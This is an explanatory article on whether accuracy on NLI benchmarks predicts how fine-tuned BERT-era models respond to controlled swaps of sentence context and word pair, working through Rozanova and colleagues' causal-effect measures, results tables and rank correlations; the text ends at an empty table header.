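# Does accuracy on MNLI and ANLI predict how fine-tuned language models handle changes of context and word pair?

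## Inference benchmarks, fine-tuned models and what a perturbation tests

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers use NLI as a general test of language understanding because many parts of meaning can affect the label, including negation, quantifiers, tense and the range of things a word applies to.

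In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators instructions with one example of each label, all using the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may or may not be puppies, and the premise gives no reason for the running.
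- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the right label is neutral if they may describe different boats. Some disagreement over labels is therefore unavoidable.

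Since about 2019, the best models fine-tuned for natural language inference have labelled roughly nine in ten ordinary test items correctly. Some of these models give the wrong answer when an experimenter changes the sentence frame or the word pair. Whether benchmark accuracy predicts how models handle such changes depends a good deal on the measure and the models compared.

### The benchmarks and the models

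SNLI, the Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has about 570,000 sentence pairs, all with photo captions as premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, government reports and travel guides. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" score for those five and a "mismatched" score for the other five. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, which consists of three rounds of items whose hypotheses people wrote to make a current model fail. Its premises are longer passages, and its test sets contain equal numbers of the three labels.

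BERT, RoBERTa and BART are neural networks that acquire most of their abilities before they are trained on any NLI items. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developers hide 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles and adjust the network until it is good at filling them in. In fine-tuning, the network takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and a small new output layer converts its summary of that sequence into a probability for each label. Training on labelled pairs adjusts all the weights, old and new. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training pairs, and the larger of their two models scored 86.7% on matched MNLI.

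RoBERTa keeps BERT's design and changes the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT's training had stopped too early, so they trained for longer, on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. BART adds a second half, a decoder that produces text from left to right, and is pre-trained to restore passages that the developers have corrupted. For NLI, both halves receive the sentence pair, and the classifier uses the decoder's state at the last position. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, give the large models' matched MNLI scores as 86.6% for BERT, 90.2% for RoBERTa and 89.9% for BART. For comparison, when Williams and colleagues checked MNLI, individual annotators' labels agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time. InfoBERT (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which also recurs in this literature, is a method of fine-tuning BERT-type models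 that adds two terms to the training objective, meant to make the models more robust.

All of this work is on BERT-era models. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters and learned NLI from labelled pairs much like those it was tested on. Current general-purpose language models are far larger and usually receive the task as a written instruction. Only new experiments can show whether a weakness found in RoBERTa persists in them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) is one such experiment, returning to corrupted inputs with large language models.

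### Contexts and word pairs

Ordinary benchmark items differ in many ways, so a wrong answer rarely has one obvious cause. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, reduce the task to items with two variable parts, a context and a word pair. The context is a sentence frame that the premise and hypothesis share, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast". The word pair is the two related terms that fill the blank, such as "fruit" in the premise and "raspberries" in the hypothesis. Someone who ate no fruit ate no raspberries, so this item is an entailment.

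In the positive frame "I ate some ___ for breakfast", the word pair is the same, but the entailment from fruit to raspberries no longer holds. Someone who ate some fruit did not necessarily eat raspberries. The entailment now holds in the opposite direction, from raspberries to fruit.

X ⊑ Y means that every X is a Y, and f(X) is the sentence formed by putting X into the context f. The context is *upward* if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever X ⊑ Y, and *downward* if f(Y) entails f(X) whenever X ⊑ Y. In other words, moving to a more general term preserves truth in an upward context, and moving to a more specific term preserves truth in a downward one. Negation is the most familiar source of downward contexts, but "Every ___ is on sale" is also downward, since if every fruit is on sale, then every raspberry is. Some contexts are neither, such as "I ate exactly three ___", since a person who ate exactly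 three raspberries may also have eaten an apple.

| Context | Premise "raspberries", hypothesis "fruit" | Premise "fruit", hypothesis "raspberries" |
|---|---|---|
| Upward: "I ate some ___ for breakfast" | Entailment | Not an entailment |
| Downward: "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" | Not an entailment | Entailment |

A model has to combine the direction of the context with the direction of the word pair to get all four cells right. A model that used only the word pair, answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis had the more general term, would get the upper row right and the lower row wrong. This systematic error would barely lower its score on a benchmark with few downward items, so the model could still score high.

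### What an unchanged prediction means

A perturbation is a controlled edit to an item. The experimenter compares the model's predictions on the original and edited versions. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) distinguishes edits that change the correct label, edits that preserve it, and edits that destroy the input's meaning, so that no label is correct. An unchanged prediction means something different in each case.

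A relevant change is one that alters the correct label. For example, replacing the negative context with the positive one changes the label of the item with "fruit" and "raspberries" from entailment to neutral. A model that gives the same answer both times is wrong at least once. A model's *sensitivity* is the share of relevant changes on which its prediction changes.

An irrelevant change leaves the correct label the same. For example, if "fruit" and "raspberries" are replaced with "seafood" and "oysters" in the same negative context, the item is still an entailment, and a model that handles such items properly will not change its prediction. The rate of *needless flips* is the share of irrelevant changes on which the prediction changes anyway.

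Both kinds of test have counterparts in CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. Its "invariance tests" make edits that should not change the output, and its "directional expectation tests" make edits that should change it in a known direction. Testers can run both on unlabelled text, because they only need to know how the predictions before and after the edit should relate. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted such tests because ordinary test items tend to share the biases of the training items, so accuracy can overstate how well a model will do elsewhere.

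Sensitivity and the rate of needless flips mean little separately. A system that answers "non-entailment" to everything makes no needless flips, but its sensitivity is zero. One that chooses between two answers by tossing a fair coin changes its prediction on half of the relevant changes and half of the irrelevant ones. A good model has both high sensitivity and a low rate of needless flips.

Even a wide gap does not establish that the answers are right. Suppose there are two labels and the edit is relevant. If the prediction changes, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, and sensitivity counts the two cases alike. For example, take the model that uses only the word pair, and reverse the pair in the negative context so that "raspberries" is in the premise and "fruit" in the hypothesis. The correct label changes from entailment to non-entailment, while the model's answer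 changes from non-entailment to entailment. The model counts as sensitive even though it is wrong on both items. Similarly, a model that keeps its answer after an irrelevant change may be wrong both times. Sensitivity and needless flips only measure whether predictions change, so one still needs accuracy on the items to know whether the predictions are correct.

The last kind of edit destroys information a reader would need. For example, sorting the words of the hypothesis about raspberries alphabetically gives "any breakfast did eat for I not raspberries". When Gupta and colleagues did this to the hypotheses in MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model kept its original prediction on 79% of them, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three labels at random. An unchanged prediction here is a warning that the model may have reached its original answer without using word order, perhaps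 by relying on wording associated with a particular label in MNLI.

This is only a warning, though, because a sorted item has no correct label and a three-label classifier cannot decline to answer. Gupta and colleagues go further and claim that their edits erase any informative signal, which seems too strong for sorting, since sorting keeps every word of the original. Their human annotators did judge 94% of the sorted texts to be meaningless, but they were asked whether the text made sense, not whether they could guess the original item's label. A patient reader could probably reconstruct the sentence about raspberries, so we cannot tell from an unchanged prediction whether a model recovered the lost order or never used it.

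### Two-class accuracy and its baseline

Ordinary benchmarks and tests of upward and downward contexts use different sets of labels, which complicates comparisons between them. HELP, a training set of automatically generated items on such contexts, has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. To compare models trained on HELP with models trained on MNLI, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" and recomputed the benchmark scores as two-class accuracy.

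Merging neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" makes a test easier, since confusing the two no longer counts as an error. It also raises the constant-answer baseline, the score a system gets by always giving the same answer. With three equally common labels, this baseline is 33% before merging and about 67% after, because two thirds of the items are then "non-entailment". The baseline depends on the mix of labels. Bowman and colleagues give 66% for SNLI after merging and 71% for SICK, an older dataset with fewer entailments.

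Random guessing does worse than always giving the more common answer. A system that picks among the three original labels with equal probability outputs "entailment" a third of the time, so after merging its expected accuracy is (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56%. A two-class score of 60%, which may look like modest competence, is better than random guessing but worse than always giving the more common answer.

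RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI reaches 94.1% two-class accuracy on matched MNLI, far above any baseline. On the second round of ANLI the same model gets 52.9%, less than either the constant answer or random guessing would, partly because ANLI's items were meant to defeat models of this type. When a score falls below the baseline, the label mapping is also worth checking, because released models differ in which output number stands for which label, and a wrong mapping can make a score much lower. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) say in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, the preprint of the same study, that they checked the mappings as well as they could, and they ask others to verify the results before reusing them.

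### Three senses of "predict"

Researchers in this field use "robustness" in different senses. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of the weaknesses of NLI data and models, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) call a model robust if it performs about as well on altered data as on the original test set. Rozanova and her co-authors use the word for a low rate of needless flips. The two measures can differ, since a model may flip on a tenth of the items and keep its accuracy if the flips correct as many errors as they introduce.

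"Predict" needs more care still, because the claim that accuracy predicts robustness can be about three different comparisons.

One comparison is across architectures, and tests whether RoBERTa and BART, which beat BERT on MNLI, also respond better to changes of context and word pair. This comparison matters to somebody choosing among released models, but it is also the most confounded, because such models differ in size, pre-training text and often fine-tuning data as well as design. Schlegel and colleagues therefore insist on distinguishing an architecture from a trained model. A systematic failure may come from the training data, in which case the same architecture trained on other data might not show it, or from the architecture, in which case every model built that way would show it.

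We can also test whether accuracy predicts robustness across training runs of one architecture, by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI several times and varying only the order of the training items and the random starting weights of the output layer. Such runs differ very little in accuracy. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), three such trials of the smaller BERT model scored 83.3% with a spread of 0.1 points. If robustness varied widely among runs that close together, we could not use their accuracy to identify the most robust one.

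The remaining comparison is between one fine-tuned model before and after further training on a dataset such as HELP, to see whether benchmark accuracy and robustness rise or fall together. The extra training may make the model more robust but less accurate on the benchmark, if it learns to handle downward contexts while losing some of what it had learned from MNLI.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the others are no. For example, RoBERTa could score higher than BERT on both measures even if accuracy didn't help rank individual BERT runs on the other measure, and even if further training raised one measure and lowered the other.

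## Eight models tested by swapping contexts and word pairs

Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas tested eight fine-tuned models by replacing either the context or the word pair of an item and keeping the other the same. They counted how often each model's answer changed and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. They released a preprint in 2023 and presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in Turin in May 2024.

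### Building the test items

The items come from NLI-XY, a dataset that Rozanova and colleagues built for their earlier paper on contexts and word pairs. They took the contexts from HELP and from MED, a hand-curated test set on upward and downward contexts. Most items in those two collections are pairs of sentences that differ in one term. Removing that term leaves a context, which the collection already labels as upward or downward. Words such as "no", "all" and "some" stay in the context because they determine whether it is upward or downward.

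Most of the word pairs come from MoNLI, a dataset that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* to test how models combine word meaning with negation. Rozanova and colleagues added a few phrase pairs by hand, such as "brown sugar" and "sugar", or "sentence" and "sentence about oranges".

They then put the word pairs into the contexts in every grammatical combination. To determine which combinations were grammatical, they marked each term as a singular, plural or mass noun, and each blank with the kind of noun that fits it. They did not filter out sentences that make no sense, so the dataset contains items such as "All fruit study English".

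Some word pairs, such as "computer" and "pomegranate", are unrelated, meaning that neither term includes the other. The direction of the context and the relation between the two terms together determine the correct label, as follows.

| Context | Hypothesis has the more general term | Hypothesis has the more specific term | Terms are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
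| Downward | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |

The test portion has 5,356 items, 2,708 with upward contexts and 2,648 with downward ones. It shares no contexts or word pairs with the rest of the dataset. Unrelated pairs make up 1,018 of the items (19%). Entailments make up 2,169, so a system that always answers "non-entailment" gets 59.5% right.

### Measures from arithmetic problems

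The idea of comparing relevant and irrelevant swaps in this way comes from work on arithmetic. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave GPT-type language models short word problems, each consisting of a story and some numbers. They changed the numbers in two ways:

- Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends, then 35 candies among 5 friends. The correct answer changes from 3 to 7.
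- A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each, then 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each. The correct answer is 130 both times.

They did the same with the stories. Replacing a story about 6 cases of 17 T-shirts with one about 17 friends who each need 6 tickets for a ride leaves the answer at 102, while replacing a subtraction story with an addition story changes it. A model that does the arithmetic should change its answer when, and only when, the correct answer changes.

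In NLI-XY, the context corresponds to the story, the word pair to the numbers, and the correct label to the answer. Rozanova and colleagues draw the possible influences on a model's prediction as a causal diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows. On the desired routes, the context affects the prediction only through its direction, the word pair affects it only through the relation between the two terms, and direction and relation together determine the label.

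The diagram also has undesired arrows that go straight to the prediction. Two start from the wording of the context and the wording of the word pair. A model follows one of these if it answers "non-entailment" because a word often accompanied that label in training. Two more start from the direction alone and the relation alone. A model uses direction alone if it answers "non-entailment" in every downward context, whatever the word pair.

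An experimenter can't change the direction of a context without also changing some of its words, so Rozanova and colleagues follow Stolfo and colleagues and compare two quantities. The "total causal effect" is the model's sensitivity, or how often its prediction changes when a swap alters the correct label, by whatever route. The "direct causal effect" is its rate of needless flips, or how often its prediction changes when a swap alters the wording but not the direction or the relation.

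The calculation is simple. Let n be an item, n′ the item after the swap, and y and y′ the model's predictions for them. Then

CP(n, n′) = 1 if y ≠ y′, and 0 if y = y′.

For a set I of such pairs of items, the rate is the average

(1/|I|) × Σ CP(n, n′).

All the measures use the same formula and differ only in the set I. There are two possible predictions, entailment and non-entailment, so a move from neutral to contradiction does not count as a change.

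In the preprint, Rozanova and colleagues defined the effects differently, as the average prediction after the swap minus the average prediction before it. This works poorly when labels can change in both directions. If half of the relevant swaps turn entailment into non-entailment and the other half do the reverse, a perfect reasoner's changes cancel out and its "total causal effect" is zero. The 2024 version counts changes in either direction. The word-pair results are identical in the two versions, so the problem was probably in the preprint's formula and not in the experiment.

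### The four sets of swaps

Rozanova and colleagues made one set of swaps for each measure. In the table, a slash separates the premise from the hypothesis.

| Swap | Before | After | Correct label | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant change of context | You can't live without fruit / strawberries | All fruit / strawberries study English | Non-entailment, then entailment | 14,270 |
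| Irrelevant change of context | He has no interest in seafood / oysters | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters | Entailment both times | 20,910 |
| Relevant change of word pair | There's a cat on the pc / machine | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree | Entailment, then non-entailment | 22,640 |
| Irrelevant change of word pair | There are no students / first-year students yet | There are no people / women yet | Entailment both times | 25,960 |

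The two negative words in "You can't live without ___" cancel out, so the context is upward. Someone who can't live without strawberries can't live without fruit, but the reverse does not follow. "All ___ study English" is downward, so replacing "fruit" with "strawberries" gives an entailment.

To make the context swaps, Rozanova and colleagues drew a random sample of 400 items, which they call seeds. For each seed, they searched NLI-XY for all items with the same word pair in a different context, then sorted these by whether the direction and the label had changed. This produced an average of about 36 relevant and 52 irrelevant context swaps per seed. For the word-pair swaps, they kept the context and searched for other word pairs.

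### Scores of four imaginary systems

It is easier to interpret the models' scores after working out what some very simple systems would get.

For both contexts and word pairs, a perfect reasoner changes its answer on every relevant swap (100% sensitivity) and on no irrelevant swap (0% needless flips). A system that always gives the same answer scores zero on all four measures.

If a system ignores the input and answers "entailment" with probability p, its answer changes from "entailment" to "non-entailment" with probability p(1 − p). The reverse change is equally likely, so the total is 2p(1 − p). This rate is the same on every measure because the system cannot tell relevant swaps from irrelevant ones. It is 50% when p is one half but only 9.5% when p is 5%, so a system that guesses can easily get a low rate of needless flips if it strongly favors one answer.

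The system that uses only the word pair treats every context as upward. Changing the context never changes its answer, so its context sensitivity and its rate of needless flips are both zero. It looks perfectly robust to changes of context if judged only by needless flips, but it gets every related word pair in a downward context wrong.

The system also never changes its answer needlessly when the word pair changes, because an irrelevant swap preserves the relation between the terms. Its sensitivity to word pairs is high but can fall short of 100%. In upward contexts its answers are all correct, so it changes its answer on every relevant swap. It can miss a relevant swap in a downward context, such as "There is no ___ here". Replacing "fruit" and "raspberries" with "computer" and "pomegranate" in that sentence changes the correct label from entailment to non-entailment. The system answers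 "non-entailment" both times, first because "raspberries" is the more specific term and then because the new terms are unrelated.

One can estimate how often this happens from the counts of word pairs in the test portion. Every relevant swap in a downward context is between a word pair with the more specific term in the hypothesis and either a pair with the more general term in the hypothesis or an unrelated pair. Downward contexts contain 1,066 pairs with the more general term in the hypothesis and 516 unrelated pairs. If the swaps follow these proportions, the system changes its answer on 1,066/1,582, or about 67%, of relevant swaps in downward contexts. Together with 100% in upward contexts, this gives a sensitivity of about 84%.

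| System | Context: sensitivity | Context: needless flips | Word pair: sensitivity | Word pair: needless flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Same answer every time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses "entailment" with probability p | 2p(1 − p) | 2p(1 − p) | 2p(1 − p) | 2p(1 − p) |
| Treats every context as upward | 0% | 0% | About 84% | 0% |

This system's shortcut runs directly from the relation between the terms to the prediction. The needless-flip measures miss it because neither covers that arrow of the causal diagram. Rozanova and colleagues say in the preprint that they did not estimate that direct effect, and they suspect that RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI uses this shortcut.

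### Results for changes of context

The eight models are three base models, the same three after further training on HELP, and two models trained on several benchmarks at once. The last two are a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and an NLI version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and an InfoBERT model trained on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. In the table, the gap is sensitivity minus needless flips. Some gaps are off by 0.1 from the difference between the two columns shown because Rozanova and colleagues rounded after subtracting.

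| Model and training data | Sensitivity | Needless flips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 46.8% | 41.2% | 5.6 |
| BERT-base, SNLI and HELP | 48.5% | 40.6% | 7.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 8.1% | 10.7% | −2.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 82.8% | 16.3% | 66.5 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 13.0% | 13.6% | −0.6 |
| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 79.1% | 18.9% | 60.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.1 |
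| InfoBERT, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI | 17.6% | 12.7% | 4.9 |

RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI changes its answer on 8.1% of the context swaps that alter the correct label and on 10.7% of those that don't. So replacing a negative context with a positive one affects its answers about as much as replacing one negative context with another. BART's two rates are also close, at 13.0% and 13.6%. No model without HELP training has a gap of more than six points between the two rates.

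More of the usual training data barely raised context sensitivity. The RoBERTa model trained on four datasets, including the adversarial ANLI, scores 9.3%, compared with 8.1% for the one trained on MNLI alone. After training on HELP, RoBERTa reaches 82.8% and BART 79.1%, but their rates of needless flips rise by five or six points.

Rozanova and colleagues' summary rates the two RoBERTa models without HELP training "Highest" for robustness to context changes and "Lowest" for sensitivity. Both ratings follow from the numbers, but calling these models highly robust is misleading because they rarely change their predictions when the context changes, even when they should.

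Rates of about 10% on both measures are close to what a system gets if it always gives the same answer, if it guesses "entailment" 5% of the time, or if it treats every context as upward. The context results alone can't distinguish these explanations, so we also need the word-pair results.

### Results for changes of word pair

| Model and training data | Sensitivity | Needless flips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
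| BERT-base, SNLI | 35.0% | 34.1% | 0.9 |
| BERT-base, SNLI and HELP | 36.1% | 33.2% | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 61.3% | 34.3% | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 75.4% | 27.6% | 47.8 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 61.8% | 34.2% | 27.5 |
| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 76.6% | 26.8% | 49.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 68.2% | 29.4% | 38.8 |
| InfoBERT, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI | 67.4% | 29.1% | 38.4 |

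The same RoBERTa model that hardly responds to changes of context changes its answer on 61.3% of relevant word-pair swaps and 34.3% of irrelevant ones. Both rates would be zero if it always gave the same answer, and they would be equal if it guessed at random, so it is doing neither. Its answers depend on the two terms and, to some extent, on how they are related.

This fits a tendency to treat all contexts as upward. Rozanova and colleagues found more direct evidence of this tendency in the paper that introduced NLI-XY, where they plotted each model's errors on a grid of word pairs against contexts. The models trained on MNLI systematically treated downward contexts as upward, and their answers followed the relation between the terms.

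RoBERTa is still some way from the imaginary system, which would have a word-pair sensitivity of about 84% and no needless flips. RoBERTa's rate of needless flips is high, at 34.3%. Suppose that, among word pairs with the same relation in the same context, the model gives the less common answer to a random share e. An irrelevant swap then changes the answer with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 34.3% when e is about 22%. So RoBERTa seems to rely strongly on the word pair, but to give the less common answer for about one pair in five, perhaps because it fails to identify how the terms are related or because particular words favour one label.

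Accuracy on NLI-XY would not have revealed this. A system that treats every context as upward gets all the upward items right, plus the 516 unrelated pairs in downward contexts, for a total of 60.2% of the test portion. Rozanova and colleagues report an accuracy of 59.0% for RoBERTa and 60.6% for BART, both fine-tuned on MNLI. These scores are close to 60.2%, but they are about as close to the 59.5% that a system would get by always answering "non-entailment". Only the swaps distinguish the two systems, because always giving the same answer would result in a word-pair sensitivity of zero.

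### BERT, RoBERTa and BART compared

When trained on MNLI, RoBERTa and BART differ by less than one point on both word-pair measures and by at most five points on both context measures, even though BART has a decoder and was pre-trained differently. This suggests that network design matters less here than what the two models share, such as the MNLI training data.

BERT's context sensitivity is 46.8%, almost six times RoBERTa's, but most of this is no help because BERT also changes its answer needlessly on 41.2% of irrelevant context swaps. For word pairs, its rates of useful and needless changes are less than a percentage point apart. BERT's answers change often, but whether they change has little to do with whether the correct label does. Its rates are clearly higher for contexts than for word pairs, whereas a model that guessed without using its input would have the same rate on all four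 measures. This difference is unsurprising for a model that reacts to wording, because a new context replaces most of the sentence.

The BERT model is the smaller "base" version and was fine-tuned only on SNLI, which is built from photo captions, whereas RoBERTa and BART are large models fine-tuned on MNLI. Because the models differ in size, pre-training and fine-tuning data, these results can't be attributed to BERT's design.

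This BERT model may also be a poor example of its kind. Rozanova and colleagues report a two-class accuracy of 76.6% on SNLI, while the model card of another BERT-base model fine-tuned on SNLI, *bert base snli*, lists a three-class accuracy of 90.88% on the test set. Merging two classes can never lower accuracy, so a well-trained BERT-base model should score at least 90% on the two-class version. Swapping the entailment label with one of the others wouldn't explain the gap, because that would have lowered the score to about a third. The model may have been poorly fine-tuned or given input in the wrong format, and until someone checks, the two BERT rows are weak evidence about BERT.

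### Flips and correct answers

Sensitivity also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. With the proportions used above, the system that treats every context as upward gets about two fifths of its sensitivity to word pairs from swaps in downward contexts where it is wrong both before and after the swap.

A system that treated every upward context as downward and vice versa, but still answered "non-entailment" for unrelated terms, would get every related word pair wrong and have an accuracy of 19% on the test portion. Yet on context swaps it would have a sensitivity of 100% and no needless flips, the same as a perfect reasoner. The word-pair measures would partly reveal its errors, with a sensitivity of about two thirds. No real model in the experiment is likely to behave like this. We can infer that the high context sensitivity of the RoBERTa and BART models with HELP training comes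 mostly from correct answers, but only because we know they get about 80% of NLI-XY right.

Stolfo and colleagues had a second measure that does use the correct answer, which Rozanova and colleagues did not carry over to NLI. Let g be the correct answer before the swap and g′ the correct answer after it, and let P and P′ be the probabilities that the model assigns before and after. The measure is

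½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

For a relevant swap, the score is large and positive if the model moves probability from the old answer to the new one. The system that reverses upward and downward contexts would get a negative score because it moves probability the wrong way.

Stolfo and colleagues also used this measure to compare accuracy with the response to swaps for each problem template. They counted an answer as accurate if the correct number was among the model's ten most probable answers. Accuracy had correlations of 0.24 (numbers) and 0.49 (stories) with the response to relevant swaps, and of −0.26 and −0.36 with the response to irrelevant ones. Higher accuracy therefore went with better responses to both kinds of swap, though only moderately. This may be partly because accuracy and the measure both depend on the probability of the correct answer. The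 correlations are for arithmetic problems, so they are at most a hint about what to expect in NLI.

### Uncertainty in the rates

If all of the more than 14,000 swaps in each set were independent, the standard error of RoBERTa's context rates would be about 0.2 points. The difference between 8.1% and 10.7% would then be about eight times its own standard error, and we would have to conclude that the model responds more to irrelevant changes than to relevant ones.

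But the swaps aren't independent. All swaps from one seed share the original item and its word pair, and RoBERTa's answer depends heavily on the word pair. If, at the extreme, each of the 400 seeds counts as one observation, the standard errors are about 1.5 points and the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. The true standard errors are probably between these and the ones that assume independence, but Rozanova and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They attribute the odd result to sampling error, since they drew the relevant and irrelevant sets independently, and conclude only that the two effects are of comparable size.

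The same caution applies to other small gaps. On the pessimistic assumption, BERT's gap of 5.6 points on contexts and InfoBERT's of 4.9 are both less than twice their standard errors. But the 27-point difference between RoBERTa's two word-pair rates is still about eight times its standard error, and RoBERTa's 66.5-point gap on contexts after HELP training is far too large to be explained by sampling error. These comparisons don't account for variation between training runs, because there is only one trained copy of each model.

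The relevant and irrelevant context swaps also differ in which word pairs they can include. An unrelated word pair gives "non-entailment" in every context, so it can appear in irrelevant swaps but not in relevant ones. A model that reliably answers "non-entailment" for unrelated pairs would therefore have a lower rate of needless flips, regardless of how it handles upward and downward contexts. Reporting both rates on the same word pairs would remove this problem.

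### Odd sentences

Combining word pairs and contexts by grammar alone produces many nonsensical sentences. "All fruit study English" is hard to judge as true or false, and a sentence about people arguing in front of seafood describes an implausible event. A model trained on sensible sentences might respond to such items arbitrarily, and its failure would then be weak evidence about how it handles negation or quantifiers.

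Rozanova and colleagues anticipated the objection. In their example, anyone who did not swim in a person did not swim in an Irishman. The sentences are absurd, but the inference is valid because of their form and because Irishmen are people. They consider this pattern rigid enough to make a model's treatment of such sentences interesting in its own right. They leave open, for future work, whether one should expect systematic behaviour on sentences so unlike the training data.

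The results give this defence some support. If oddness simply made the models default to "neutral", they would change their answers as rarely for word pairs as for contexts, but RoBERTa and BART respond to more than 60% of relevant word-pair swaps in the same kind of sentence. The versions trained on HELP also respond correctly to most relevant changes of context, so the odd sentences evidently contain enough information for a model of this size to answer correctly. A model trained only on MNLI might still respond to negation more often in ordinary sentences. RoBERTa's sensitivity of 8.1% on NLI-XY is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but a poor estimate of how often it would miss a negation in everyday text.

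## Whether accuracy predicted the results for those eight models

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy does not necessarily predict how a model responds to their swaps. They support this with a table that lists each model's benchmark scores beside labels such as "Low", "Mid" and "Highest". They don't calculate any correlations, although they published enough numbers to do so.

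The table below gives the two-class scores as percentages, ordered from highest to lowest MNLI score. In the last two columns, sensitivity comes before the slash and needless flips after it. The MNLI scores are for the matched set, and each model's mismatched score is within 1.2 points of its matched score.

| Model and training data | SNLI | MNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | Context | Word pair |
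|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI | 95.0 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 17.6 / 12.7 | 67.4 / 29.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 93.1 | 94.1 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 8.1 / 10.7 | 61.3 / 34.3 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 93.5 | 94.0 | 59.6 | 56.3 | 59.3 | 13.0 / 13.6 | 61.8 / 34.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 94.9 | 93.6 | 81.0 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 9.3 / 9.3 | 68.2 / 29.4 |
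| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 72.7 | 80.2 | 53.8 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 79.1 / 18.9 | 76.6 / 26.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 73.8 | 66.8 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 82.8 / 16.3 | 75.4 / 27.6 |
| BERT-base, SNLI and HELP | 75.7 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 48.5 / 40.6 | 36.1 / 33.2 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 76.6 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 46.8 / 41.2 | 35.0 / 34.1 |

Of the eight models, InfoBERT scores highest on every benchmark, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick it. But its answer stays the same for more than four in five of the context changes that should alter it. The two models that respond best to context, RoBERTa and BART with HELP training, score about 20 points lower than InfoBERT on SNLI.

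### Rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same models in the same order. It is +1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The calculation for MNLI accuracy and context sensitivity goes as follows, with rank 1 for the highest value.

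| Model | MNLI rank | Context sensitivity rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| BART, MNLI | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| BART, HELP | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| RoBERTa, HELP | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| BERT, HELP | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| BERT, SNLI | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 136, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 136)/(8 × 63) = −0.62. The same arithmetic gives the other coefficients. The ANLI ranks use each model's unweighted average accuracy over the three rounds.

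| Benchmark | Context: sensitivity | Context: needless flips | Word pair: sensitivity | Word pair: needless flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
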